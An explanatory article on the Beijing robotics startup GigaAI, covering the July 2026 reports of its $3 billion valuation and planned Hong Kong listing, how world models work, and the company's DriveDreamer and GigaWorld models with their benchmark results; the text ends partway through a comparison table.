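# GigaAI's planned Hong Kong listing and its $3 billion valuation

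## The July 2026 report, the company's correction and what followed

GigaAI is a Beijing startup that builds robots and world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change, usually given the actions taken in it. For example, a world model given a picture of a robot's hand next to a cup and an instruction to close the hand might generate a few seconds of video showing where the cup ends up. Huang Guan, the chief executive, founded the company in 2023. In July 2026 he told Bloomberg that GigaAI had almost finished raising money at a valuation of $3 billion and would be the first world-model startup in the world to go public. The next day the company said the accompanying report of a Hong Kong listing was a misreading. In September it converted to the legal form a Chinese company needs before it can list, and the press again reported that it planned to list in Hong Kong. By early December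 2026 neither a listing application nor the completion of the fundraising had become public.

The news concerns two ways of selling shares, a funding round and an initial public offering (IPO). In a funding round, a private company sells new shares to a small group of investors at a negotiated price. That price multiplied by the company's total number of shares gives its valuation, and a post-money valuation includes the new money raised. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which they trade on an exchange. GigaAI could complete either one without the other, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

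### The company and its founder

The company's Chinese name is 极佳视界 (Jijia Shijie). *Shijie* here means "field of view" and sounds the same as the Chinese word for "world" in "world model". English-language outlets translate the name differently. China Money Network's *China's GigaAI Leads World Model AI Startups in Race to IPO* (2026) uses "Jijia Vision, also known as GigaAI", while Pandaily's *Giga Vision Secures USD 28 Million in Series A2 Funding* (2025) uses "Giga Vision". Pandaily's article is about the same company, since the products in it, GigaWorld and GigaBrain, are GigaAI's.

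Zhou Jiaqi (2026), in *极佳视界或赴港IPO，冲"世界模型第一股"*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, describes GigaWorld as a world generation model, GigaAI's term for a world model that outputs the predicted scene as video or 3D. GigaBrain is a world action model, which uses predictions of the scene to choose a robot's movements. GigaAI also makes humanoid robots, called Maker and Shiguang, and devices for collecting training data. Zhou lists the carmaker FAW Group, the online retailer JD.com and the postal courier EMS among GigaAI's customers.

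Bloomberg treated GigaAI as a developer of world models. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on the same interview but introduced GigaAI as a startup in "embodied artificial intelligence and general-purpose robotics", where "embodied" means that the software runs a physical body. Huang's claim that GigaAI will be the first to list depends on which category is used, because each includes different companies.

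Huang, whose background is in machine vision, holds an engineering doctorate from the automation department of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhou reports that Huang worked at Microsoft Research Asia and at Samsung's research institute in China. At Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of chips and software for driver assistance, he led the work on visual perception, the part of a driving system that turns camera images into a description of the road. He was also a partner and the vice-president for algorithms at PhiGent Robotics, another automated-driving company. His co-founder at GigaAI, Zhu Zheng, is its chief scientist.

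In June 2026, when GigaAI announced a funding round of 1 billion yuan, Zhidongxi's *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026) had already described it as the first technology company in China to work systematically on world models and a global front-runner in applying them in industry. The article reads much like a press release. By then GigaAI had raised about 3.5 billion yuan in just over three months, and Huang was seeking more at the time of the July interview.

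### What Bloomberg reported on July 21

Huang spoke to Bloomberg during the World AI Conference, an annual industry event in Shanghai, and the story appeared on July 21. The technology desk of the Chinese portal ifeng summarised it the same morning. Its article, *世界模型开发商极佳视界最快今年上市，IPO前估值30亿美元* (2026), attributes the listing news and Huang's statements to different sources, a distinction that much of the later coverage lost.

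According to ifeng Tech's summary, Bloomberg reported that GigaAI was discussing an IPO on the Hong Kong exchange, possibly as early as that year. The summary cites no other source, named or unnamed. Bloomberg may have heard it from Huang or from someone else who knew of the discussions.

Huang's own statements were broader and included no date. He said that GigaAI was moving towards a listing and was about to complete a new round at a valuation of $3 billion, roughly 20 billion yuan, which would make it the most highly valued Chinese startup specialising in world models. He then made the claim that went into the headlines, which Outlook Business' *Chinese AI startups including GigaAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are accelerating IPO plans* gives in English as "Globally, we'll be the first to IPO among world model startups." At the conference he also said that GigaAI had begun its work before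 Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, prominent AI researchers who have each founded a world-model company in the West, and that China was well placed both in world models and in applying AI in the physical world.

When asked, Huang declined to say whether GigaAI had approached investment bankers about a listing. Banks prepare a company's listing documents and find buyers for its shares, so hiring them is one of the earliest signs that a company is working towards an IPO on a schedule. GigaAI may have already hired banks without disclosing it, or "moving towards a listing" may have described little more than an ambition.

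Huang was also raising money when he spoke. Investors in a late private round want to know when they will be able to sell, and a founder who expects to go public before every rival is telling them what they would like to hear. That does not make his statements false, but on July 21 the $3 billion was a price reported by the seller before the sale had gone through.

The IPO claim became more definite as other outlets repeated it. Zhou described GigaAI as "considering" an IPO, while The Standard said it was "planning" one, although it cited no source beyond the Bloomberg interview. The Standard was less definite about the funding. It wrote of an upcoming round "targeting" $3 billion, whereas ifeng Tech reported that Huang had described a round that was nearly done.

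Outlook Business went further than either, judging that GigaAI appeared to be the closest to an IPO of the Chinese AI startups then preparing to list, but the facts in the same article suggest otherwise. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi language models, had reportedly begun the formal step of seeking shareholder approval for a Hong Kong listing within six months. For GigaAI, the article reports only discussions and a hoped-for date. DeepSeek, the third company in the headline, was preparing to file in mainland China and to start trading in 2027. With Anthropic and OpenAI also preparing to list in the United States, it made sense for Bloomberg's editors to ask any AI founder in Shanghai that week about an IPO, and for founders to have an answer ready.

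### The company's correction of July 22

GigaAI responded in less than a day. ifeng Tech posted its summary at 10:31 on the morning of July 21, and by 8:59 the next morning the financial portal Eastmoney was carrying the company's reply, which GigaAI had given to a reporter from the *STAR Market Daily*, a Chinese financial newspaper. In Eastmoney's one-paragraph *极佳视界回应IPO传闻* (2026), the company objected to only one sentence, which said that GigaAI was considering a Hong Kong IPO as early as 2026. The company said this was a misreading of its founder's remarks in an interview and not information it had officially released. It added that there was nothing it should have disclosed but had not.

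Most of this is barely a denial. Newspaper reports about private companies are rarely official company releases, whether or not they are accurate. Chinese listed companies must announce news that could move their share price, and they routinely use the remark about disclosure to calm the market after a rumour. GigaAI had no publicly traded shares and so no such duty. It could have been in advanced talks with banks and still have had nothing that it "ought to have disclosed".

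The company did not explain what it meant by "misreading". It may have meant that no listing was under discussion, but this is hard to reconcile with the interview. The founder expected to be the first in the world to IPO, so he or she evidently intended to IPO, and the company did not dispute that quotation. It may instead have meant that Hong Kong was not yet the agreed venue, or that 2026 was the wrong year. In either case, the correction would be true, but so would the main news.

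The company traced the disputed sentence to the interview with Huang, but ifeng Tech's summary does not include the Hong Kong talks among Huang's statements. If Bloomberg learned of the talks from somebody else, a misunderstanding of Huang's words could not explain the report, and the company's reply would not refute it. If Bloomberg inferred the talks from Huang's remarks, the company's complaint may be fair. It is unclear from the published accounts where Bloomberg got the information.

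The company did not mention the $3 billion round, the claim to be China's most valuable world-model startup or the claim to be first. This does not confirm them, because the newspaper was writing about an IPO rumour and the company had no particular reason to bring up its fundraising. Nobody at GigaAI withdrew any of Huang's statements either, so on July 22, as on July 21, the only support for them was Huang's word, with no document.

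### From September to December

Eight weeks later, on September 16, Ke Yang (2026) reported in *极佳视界完成股改并计划冲刺港股IPO*, an article for the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, that GigaAI had recently become a joint-stock company. This is the Chinese corporate form with capital divided into shares, which a company must adopt before it can list. GigaAI's registered name had changed to 北京极佳视界科技股份有限公司, whose last six characters mean "joint-stock limited company". Ke added that GigaAI planned to apply to list on the Hong Kong exchange, but gave no date or source for the plan.

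That report's account of the change of form is better supported than its account of the plan to apply. The change is a matter of public record. Gasgoo's *GigaAI Completes Joint-Stock Reform, IPO on the Agenda?* (2026), published on September 18 by a news site that covers China's car industry, notes that the registration changes had recently been made public. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources for the plan to apply. Still, companies seldom go through the conversion for its own sake, and it is the first step GigaAI has taken towards a listing, beyond remarks by its founder. Gasgoo also takes it as a sign that the company has brought its governance and accounts up to the standard of a listed company, which a new entry in the company register cannot show.

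Gasgoo also cited unnamed reports that GigaAI could apply to list on the Hong Kong exchange as early as the end of 2026 and, if all went smoothly, debut in the first half of 2027. GigaAI had not confirmed any of this. Gasgoo mentioned the July correction but did not report a new one.

This timetable may reconcile the correction with what followed. The sentence GigaAI rejected in July described the company as launching an IPO in 2026. If "launching" means selling shares to the public, a 2027 debut would make that sentence wrong by a few months and the company's objection accurate, if pedantic. If it means filing an application, the September reports closely match what the company had called a misreading. GigaAI may also have changed its plans over the summer. In any of these cases, the July correction is poor evidence that GigaAI did not want to list in Hong Kong.

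GigaAI next made substantial news on October 11, when it opened a world-model research laboratory recognized by Beijing's city government, with Zhu Zheng as director. According to Yicai Global's *China's GigaAI Opens General World Model Lab in Beijing* (2026), Huang said in an interview at the ceremony that world models were fairly mature at generating lifelike video but had not yet had their breakthrough in generating actions for robots and cars. He put the field three to four years behind language models and thought it needed at least a million hours of action data to take its next step. He was much more cautious here than when he described the company's prospects in July. Yicai's article doesn't mention the listing or the round.

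GigaAI had not announced the round's completion by early December, four and a half months after Huang described it as nearly complete in his July interview. Gasgoo was still repeating that description in September. The company announced each of its three earlier rounds of 2026 when it completed them, in March, April and June, and a $3 billion valuation would be better news than any of those. The most likely explanation is that the round had not closed on the terms Huang described, though the company may be saving the news for its listing documents.

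The lack of a public application is weaker evidence, because Hong Kong allows some companies to apply confidentially. TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026) reports that T-Head filed confidentially on September 11 and that the public learned of it only on November 10, when Alibaba announced it. GigaAI has no listed parent company to make such an announcement, so it could have applied at any time after its conversion in September without outsiders knowing. An application at the end of 2026, the date in Gasgoo's timetable, might not become public until well into 2027.

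## What a world model is

In robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of software by trial and error), a world model is a learned estimate of

*p*(next state | current state, action),

which means the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action taken in it. Companies apply the name to a wider range of products, and GigaAI is one of them.

The state is a complete description of the scene at one moment, including where every object is and how fast it is moving. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, distinguishes the state from observations, such as camera images, which show only part of it. Robots never have the complete state, so many of their world models use observations instead. These models often need several recent video frames, because a single frame of a sliding cup can look just like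 a frame of a cup at rest.

An action is anything the robot does that could change the state, such as moving its gripper forward by 1 cm. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also counts a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", as a high-level action. This is a broad definition, since the instruction specifies a result but not the movements needed to achieve it.

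The estimate is a probability because the same push may make the cup slide or tip over. It is learned rather than programmed. Training adjusts a neural network to fit recorded examples of a state, an action and what came next.

### Rollouts and compounding error

A world model predicts one short step at a time. To predict further ahead, it uses each prediction as the starting state for the next. This chain of predictions is called a rollout.

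Suppose the centre of a cup is 20 cm from the edge of a table, and a gripper pushes the cup towards the edge 1 cm at a time. The world model predicts that each push moves the cup only 0.9 cm. After one push, the model puts the cup 19.1 cm from the edge instead of 19 cm, which hardly matters. But the model starts its next prediction from 19.1 cm, so the error grows to 0.2 cm. After 20 pushes, the centre of the real cup is at the edge and the cup is about to fall, but the model still puts it 2 cm from the edge.

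In this example the errors only add up, because misjudging the cup's distance from the edge doesn't affect the next push. Other errors grow even if the model makes no new mistake. If a single fingertip pushes the cup slightly left of centre, the cup veers right, which leaves the fingertip further off centre for the next push. A model that misplaces the cup sideways by 1 mm will therefore be wrong by more than 1 mm one push later.

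Let ε be the new error at each step and L the factor by which a step multiplies the error already there. If all the errors point the same way, the total after n steps is ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). With a new error of 1 mm per step, it grows like this:

| Factor L | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 mm | 3.4 mm | 4.5 mm | 4.9 mm |
| 1.0 | 1 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm |
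| 1.2 | 1 mm | 7.4 mm | 26 mm | 187 mm |

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves that, in general, the error stays bounded if L is below 1, grows at most in proportion to the number of steps if L equals 1, and can grow geometrically if L is above 1. A two-fingered gripper closing around the cup is an example of the first case, because the fingers pull the cup to the centre wherever it started.

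*Imagine to Act* (2026) measured the effect in a world model of computer screens, which predicts what a screen will show after a click or other action. The researchers generated 1,599 rollouts and counted each as usable until a step failed a quality check. After one step, 84.6% were usable, and after ten steps, 9.3% were. If every step had passed at the same rate as the first, about 19% would have been usable after ten steps, so later steps probably failed more often.

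More training data alone does not fix this, according to *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026), which studies models that generate long videos piece by piece. The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. A robot that looks at the real cup after every push starts each prediction from a fresh observation, so old errors don't build up. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also suggests training several models and distrusting a rollout when their predictions differ.

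### Where the idea came from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. In machine learning, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) did most to popularise the term. It described a player for a car-racing video game, built from three parts. The first compressed each frame of the game into 32 numbers. The second predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and a memory of what came before. The third, a small controller with 867 adjustable values, chose how to steer, accelerate and brake.

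The first two parts learned from 10,000 rounds of random play. The complete player then averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. Without the predictive part, the car wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632. In a second game, where the player dodges fireballs, the controller learned entirely inside the model's predictions and then solved the task in the actual game.

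*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, made a predictive world model a central part of a proposed design for machines that reason and plan. It reported no results, but it opened a dispute over what a world model should predict.

### Pixels, 3D scenes or a compressed representation

A world model can predict every pixel of the next frames, or it can predict a compressed representation, a list of numbers that summarises the scene. Ha and Schmidhuber's model predicted a compressed representation but could also turn it back into pictures. LeCun's design produces no pictures. One network summarises the present, another summarises the future, and a predictor learns to work out the second summary from the first.

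The argument for this is that most of a video frame doesn't affect what happens next. A pixel model has to predict the reflections on the cup's glaze and the grain of the table, which a robot doesn't need. A compressed prediction also takes less compute, so a robot can compare more possible futures in the same time.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) agrees that perfect pixels should not be the goal, but argues that drawing the picture is a good way to find out what the summary has lost. If a cup is redrawn without its handle, the summary probably left out the handle, and a robot that plans with that summary will have trouble picking up the cup. People can inspect a video more easily than a list of numbers. Pixel models can also learn from the huge supply of video on the internet. Their weakness is that a video can look right but be physically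 wrong, especially late in a rollout.

World Labs argues for a third option, predicting 3D structure. It reasons that pixels are only a projection of the world, so a city that looks flawless in a generated drone shot may become inconsistent when someone tries to drive through it. World Labs acknowledges that 3D training data is far scarcer than video and that generated shapes can contain errors, such as surfaces that pass through each other, which lead to nonsensical physics.

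World Labs sells a generator of 3D scenes, so it has a commercial interest in the approach its essay recommends. Hou and colleagues surveyed the results for robots and consider it an open question which kind of prediction works best for control. GigaAI's GigaWorld models output video or 3D scenes, an approach LeCun argues against, though nothing so far shows that it is worse.

### What world models are for

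Robot companies use world models to make training data, test policies and choose actions. A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement.

Policies learn largely from demonstrations, which people often record by steering a robot by hand, a slow process. A world model can turn one recording of a robot moving a cup into many, with different cups, tables and lighting. The new versions are synthetic data, training examples produced by a model or simulator. The generated video has to match the recorded movements. If it shows the gripper 2 cm to the left of where the recorded command would put it, the policy learns the wrong movement, even if the video looks realistic.

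For testing, engineers connect the policy to the world model instead of a real robot. The policy chooses a movement, the model generates the camera images that would result, and the policy responds to those images. This avoids damage to a real robot and lets engineers repeat a test many times from the same scene. In the video models that *StressDream* (2026) describes, the initial random noise determines which possible future the model generates. A tester can therefore choose the noise to steer towards an unlucky future instead of waiting for one to occur by chance.

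Testing a policy requires long rollouts, in which the world model's errors compound and make the results much less reliable. If the policy drops a cup in the model, the cause may be a prediction error rather than the policy. It is worse when a policy succeeds only because the model is wrong. A policy that trains or plans inside a flawed model can come to rely on the flaws, for example by sliding cups across a gap that the model failed to predict.

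A robot can also use a world model while it works. It can simulate several possible pushes and carry out the one with the best predicted result. Or it can generate a video of the task going well and pass it to a second network, an inverse dynamics model, which infers the movements that lead from one frame to the next. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes this second method and three others, in which the policy (the network that controls the robot) uses the video model's internal features without waiting for a finished video, generates video and movements together, or predicts video only during training.

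### Testing the definition

Three other kinds of software resemble world models. One is the language model, which also predicts what comes next, but predicts text. It can generate the answer that a cup pushed off a table will fall without estimating where the cup is.

A physics simulator is closer to a world model, because it also takes a state and an action and computes the next state. It uses equations that people wrote, so it follows the laws of motion only as far as those equations do. But someone has to supply the shape, weight and friction of every object, whereas a video world model can start from a photograph.

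A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It estimates *p*(action | observation, instruction) and does not predict the next state. Hou and colleagues relate VLAs to world models through a joint distribution over the robot's possible actions and future observations. You get a policy if you ignore the future observations, and a world model if you fix the actions. Ignoring the actions instead gives a passive video predictor, which continues a scene without being told what anyone in it will do.

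**A text-to-video generator that accepts no actions** is such a passive predictor. Runway's *Introducing General World Models* (2023) described the company's video generator Gen-2 as a very early and limited world model, on the grounds that realistic video requires some understanding of physics and motion. That is a fair point, but such a model can't be used to test what would happen if the gripper moved left instead of right. Hou and colleagues exclude models that only generate plausible futures. Treating the prompt as an action doesn't solve the problem, because a prompt such as "the gripper pushes the cup off the table" already states the outcome that the model was supposed to predict.

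Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a model, built on a later video generator, that produces video frame by frame and accepts camera movements and robot commands as it runs. The robot version meets the strict definition of a world model, though that doesn't mean its predictions are accurate.

**A generator of static 3D scenes** supplies a state but no next state. World Labs' Marble turns text or images into a 3D environment that users can explore, with solid surfaces that a physics engine can use. If a cup falls in that environment, the physics engine moves it, not Marble. The Shanghai laboratory also warns against mistaking these surfaces for a learned model of how things move. Moving a camera through the scene does change the view, so Marble could count as a world model for an agent that only looks around and can't touch anything.

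**A digital twin of a city**, a 3D replica that sensors keep up to date, usually isn't a world model either, because it records only the current state. If it also forecasts traffic with equations that engineers wrote, it contains a simulator. It contains a world model only if part of it has learned from data how traffic changes when, for example, the city closes a bridge. The Shanghai laboratory would reserve the name "world model" for systems that represent a state, model how it changes and make testable predictions. It adds that scale alone does not qualify a model of a whole society.

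The hardest case, and the one that matters most for GigaAI, is **a robot policy that learned to predict video but skips the prediction when it runs**. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict both future video and robot movements, then removed the video part before using it. On RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, this policy succeeded in 91.8% of trials. Two versions that generated future video before acting succeeded in 90.6% and 91.3%, and a version with no video training succeeded in 83.8%. Learning to predict video improved the success rate considerably, but predicting it at run time brought no further improvement and made the robot slower.

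Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, found that this holds only for familiar tasks. They used the same video model and data to train a Fast-WAM-type policy and one that generates the future first. On a standard benchmark close to the training data, the two scored 97.6% and 98.5%. On three real-robot tasks absent from training, with 20 trials each, the policy that skipped prediction succeeded 13.3% of the time and the other 80.0%. Kapoor and colleagues were promoting their own shortcut, which keeps most of the benefit with a fraction of the computation, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance or an unlucky choice of tasks.

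By the strict definition, a policy that skips the prediction is not a world model while it runs, because it doesn't output a next state. Fast-WAM's video part isn't one during training either, because it never receives the robot's actions. Ha and Schmidhuber's earlier racing controller also skipped this step, steering from the internal memory of the predictive part without first rolling out a future. GigaAI has a policy of this type. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (2026), its technical report, describes using future video as a training signal and having the robot generate only actions, which takes 85 milliseconds. Its early training includes predicting video from actions, so at that stage the network was learning a world model by that strict definition.

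### How GigaAI uses the term

In a September talk, Mao Jiming, a partner and vice-president at GigaAI, divided general world models into world generation and world action. According to Gasgoo's *GIGAAI's Mao Jiming* (2026), world generation predicts how the world changes given specific actions, and world action predicts actions from observations. The output of each can serve as input to the other, forming a loop.

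Mao's description of world generation matches the strict definition almost word for word. His description of world action is the definition of a policy, and a VLA that does not predict the future would meet it. The definition in the tutorial on world action models also requires the model to learn to predict what the robot will see. GigaAI's products may well do this, but the name alone does not guarantee it.

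The company also has a five-level roadmap, L1 to L5. Mao presented it in September, and Yicai Global described it in somewhat different words in October.

L1 generates lifelike video. Yicai lists short AI dramas and game content as its uses, and Mao considered it ready to sell. Neither Yicai nor Mao requires an L1 model to accept actions, so an ordinary text-to-video generator would qualify without being a world model in the strict sense.

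Yicai and Mao describe L2 differently. Yicai says the model turns its understanding of the surroundings into a sequence of actions for a car or a robot, which makes it a policy. Mao says the model incorporates actions to learn cause and effect, which sounds more like a world model. The difference affects how to read Huang's October remark that the field has had no breakthrough at L2. If Yicai's description is right, Huang was saying that world models cannot yet control robots well, but if Mao's is right, he was saying that they do not yet reliably predict what actions do, which would be a more serious admission for a company that sells them.

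L3 adds accurate geometry, so a machine can measure the generated space and navigate it. A static scene generator could qualify if its measurements were right.

At L4, the model also has to predict the physical effects of actions. Mao included hidden properties that a camera can't capture, which for the cup would be things like its weight and its friction with the table. This level most clearly requires *p*(next state | current state, action).

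L5 is the least clearly defined level. Yicai describes a model that understands an open, constantly changing environment in which many agents interact. Mao described one that keeps learning from its own interactions with the real world. A model could have either ability without the other.

The levels therefore mix kinds of output (video, movements, 3D space) with degrees of quality. A model can meet the strict definition and still be far from L4, like Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 model of a single racing game. A company can also sell an L1 product as a world model even if the product doesn't predict the effects of actions.

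Like GigaAI, other companies use the term "world model" broadly. In *What are AI 'world models'*, Chang (2026) reported for the *South China Morning Post* that a growing number of Chinese companies do so, and Runway had done the same in the United States in 2023. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition among researchers. It proposes separate names for models that predict the effects of actions and models that only generate realistic scenes. Lu Jiwen of Tsinghua University, who chairs the academic committee of GigaAI's laboratory, uses the narrower meaning. He said at the laboratory's opening that a world model predicts how things evolve under specific actions.

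## GigaAI's models that generate scenes: DriveDreamer and GigaWorld

GigaAI first built scene generators for driving, then for robots. DriveDreamer (2023) generates short videos of traffic, GigaWorld-0 (2025) makes training data for robot policies, and GigaWorld-1 (2026) tests those policies.

### DriveDreamer

*DriveDreamer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) described the driving model in the year Huang founded GigaAI. Its authors include Huang, Zhu Zheng and Tsinghua's Lu Jiwen.

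DriveDreamer is a diffusion model, and the GigaWorld video models work in much the same way. To train one, engineers mix random noise into a real image and have a neural network estimate the noise. If z is the image and ε the noise, the network receives

αz + σε,

where α and σ set the proportions. Training reduces the squared difference between ε and the network's estimate of it. The mixtures range from slightly grainy pictures to pure static. To make a new image, the network starts from static and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step until a picture remains. For video, it cleans up many frames together so that they match. In practice z is a compressed version of the image, which saves computation.

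The network could turn static into any street, so Wang and colleagues guide it with a description of the road. Software takes the lane boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings from a map and draws them from the viewpoint of the car's camera. The network receives this drawing with the noisy image, so each line sits where the road marking should appear. Three-dimensional boxes mark the positions of other vehicles and pedestrians, and a text prompt sets the weather and time of day.

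DriveDreamer uses a second network, ActionFormer, to predict the layout of each future frame from the initial layout and the car's speed and heading. Without ActionFormer, someone would have to supply those layouts, and DriveDreamer would not be a world model in the strict sense. If the car turns left, for example, ActionFormer predicts that the lane lines and parked cars will shift to the right of the picture, and the diffusion model generates a matching street scene.

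The model first learned to generate single images and then 32-frame clips, both from known road layouts. In the last stage, it learned to predict 16 frames, or just over a second of video at 448 by 256 pixels, from one starting image and the car's actions. Wang and colleagues built it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator, and trained it on nuScenes, a public collection of real drives. The training set had 700 videos of about 20 seconds each, filmed by six cameras.

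On FVD, which measures how much generated videos differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), DriveDreamer scored 341 and an older system, DriveGAN, scored 391. A version of DriveDreamer that skipped the training on road layouts scored 363, so just over half of the improvement came from using a diffusion model. Adding 4,000 generated images to the training set of BEVFusion, a program that detects objects in 3D, raised its accuracy score from 32.8 to 35.8, but a second detector gained only 0.7 points.

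Wang and colleagues also had DriveDreamer predict the car's path over the next three seconds. Its average error was 0.29 metres, the same as that of a rival program that used only the car's past movements and no camera images. A program can do well on this test mostly by assuming that the car will carry on as before. DriveDreamer's predicted paths did lead to slightly fewer collisions (0.15% against 0.19%).

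The DriveDreamer paper presents the model as the first world model built from real-world driving. *World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a survey, lists it as one of several driving world models from 2023 and credits it with controllable video and "simplified interactive features". DriveDreamer supports Huang's July claim that GigaAI began before Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun if Huang meant their companies, but LeCun's position paper on world models came out a year before DriveDreamer.

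DriveDreamer-2 (2024) added a language model that generates the movements of surrounding traffic from a typed request, such as a car cutting in. DriveDreamer4D and ReconDreamer then used generated video to repair 3D reconstructions of recorded drives, so engineers could view a street from positions the car never occupied.

### GigaWorld-0: one demonstration becomes many

*GigaWorld-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its system as a "data engine" for vision-language-action models, with one part that generates video and another that builds 3D scenes. Suppose someone has steered a robot arm to put a cup in a sink, and GigaAI has the video and a record of the arm's movements.

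The simplest change is to the scene's appearance. Software estimates the distance and orientation of every visible surface in the recording. The video model then generates new frames from those shapes and a prompt such as "a red cup on a marble counter in dim light". The shapes and motion stay the same, so the recorded movements should still fit the new video.

Changing the viewpoint is harder, because a robot's movements are recorded relative to its base. If the base moves 10 cm to the left, the cup is 10 cm further to the right relative to the base. The software recalculates the movements so that the gripper still passes through the same points in the room. A simulator draws the arm in its new pose, and the video model fills in the rest. GigaAI had no pairs of real videos showing the same scene from both viewpoints, so it made training examples by warping each video to a new viewpoint and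 back, which damaged the picture. It then trained the model to restore the original.

A third method starts with first-person video of a human hand instead of a robot. The software removes the hand, calculates how a robot arm would have to bend to follow the same path, and has the video model draw that arm into the scene. Filming people is much cheaper than steering robots.

GigaWorld-0 can also generate a new episode. Its main video model takes one image and a written instruction and generates the video that follows. It takes no robot movements as input, so it meets the definition of a world model only if a written instruction counts as an action, as Hou and colleagues allow. To get movements for training, a separate inverse dynamics model infers the angles of 12 joints and the state of two grippers from the generated video. Both the video and the movements are therefore guesses, whereas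 the other methods start with a movement that someone made.

The 3D part builds scenes for a physics simulator. One component turns a photograph or a text description into a 3D object, and another reconstructs the room from a few photographs, with a repair step taken from ReconDreamer. The simulator also needs the physical properties of the robot arm and the cup. GigaWorld-0 adjusts the simulated arm's friction, stiffness and damping until it moves like the real one. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) estimates the cup's size, weight and friction from pictures. The software then adapts the demonstration to new cup positions or, for harder tasks, trains a policy in the simulator and records its actions.

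The 3D part uses a conventional simulator for its physics, and learned models estimate the inputs. The simulator makes solid objects less likely to pass through each other, but the estimates can be wrong because, for example, a photograph doesn't show whether a cup is full.

Both parts check for bad samples. For 3D objects, a program checks that each object was cut cleanly out of its photograph, then checks the finished shape from four sides. If an object fails, the system tries again with different settings. Each generated video gets a score that combines consistent geometry, agreement between camera views, fit with the instruction and physical plausibility. Depending on the score, GigaAI uses the video for early training or final training, or discards it. Ye and colleagues do not report how many videos fail, which would have helped show how reliable the generator is.

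The main video model uses about 2 billion parameters (adjustable values) at a time and produces 61 frames at 480 by 768 pixels. GigaAI trained it on two public robot datasets, AgiBotWorld and RoboMind, and on thousands of hours of its own recordings from 14 kinds of setting, including shops, homes and assembly lines. Shortcuts in generation made it more than 50 times faster than a standard diffusion model.

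GigaWorld-0 scored 82.07 overall on the robot section of PBench, a benchmark of generated video. Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5, of similar size, scored 79.95, and Alibaba's much larger Wan 2.2 scored 78.85. Results were more mixed on DreamGen Bench, which scores instruction following and physics separately. According to one of its two automated judges, GigaWorld-0 tied for first at following instructions on all three test sets. On physics, it came last of five models on two sets and fourth on the other, though often by small margins.

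The physics scores matter because the main objection to generated video is that it can look right but be physically wrong. GigaWorld-0's filter is supposed to catch clips in which, for example, a cup rises just before a hand touches it, but the filter relies on another AI model to judge the physics.

### GigaWorld-1 and its rivals

GigaAI trained an intermediate model, GigaWorld-0.5, which its paper *GigaWorld-Policy* describes as the base for one of the company's robot policies. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name, designed instead to estimate how well a policy would do on a real robot.

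GigaAI and Tsinghua released GigaWorld-1 on July 15, six days before Bloomberg published its interview with Huang. According to *极佳视界联合清华大学发布具身世界模型GigaWorld-1* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial newspaper *Securities Times*, the release included the technical report, the model, the data and a benchmark. GigaAI's *Giga World 1* is the public download page for the model. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence, so competitors can use it commercially for free.

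GigaWorld-1 takes recent video from a robot's head and wrist cameras, along with the movements it is about to make, and generates the next stretch of video from all the cameras. It also accepts a text description. This design fits the strict definition of a world model much better than GigaWorld-0's main video model.

The way the model receives the movements greatly affects how closely it follows them. For the head camera, software draws the gripper's future positions onto the image. The wrist cameras move with the arm, so for them the software supplies a map of each pixel's future viewing direction. Ma and colleagues compared this method with supplying the movements as a separate stream of numbers. They measured how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.158 with no movements supplied, 0.162 with the separate stream, and 0.353 with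 the drawn positions and direction maps.

To limit compounding error, the model always keeps the first frame of the rollout in memory, together with summaries of recent and older frames. The first frame preserves details such as the colour of a cup. Adding memory to a small version of Wan cut its FVD in the last eight seconds of a 40-second rollout from 321 to 98. Even with memory, the score worsened steadily during the rollout, from 35 in the first eight seconds to 98 in the last eight.

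GigaWorld-1 comes in two sizes, Nano and Plus, both built on Alibaba's open Wan models. Its training data totals about 12,980 hours: 5,377 from public robot datasets, 3,894 from GigaAI's own robots, 2,411 of people using their hands and 1,298 of general and physics videos. Ma and colleagues trained the rival models on the same data before comparing them. The scores below run from 0 to 1. The average covers six measures, three of which are shown.

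| Model | Parameters | Image quality | Similarity to real video | Path of the arm | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-1-Plus | 5 billion | 0.677 | 0.934 | 0.356 | 0.683 |
| GigaWorld-1-Nano | 1.3 billion | 0.680 | 0.891 | 0.353 | 0.672 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 2 billion | 0.718 | 0.678 | 0.177 | 0.612 |
| Wan 2.2 | 5 billion | 0.698 | 0.585 | 0.164 | 0.595 |
| LTX 2.3 | 22 billion | 0.697 | 0.538 | 0.148 | 0.578 |
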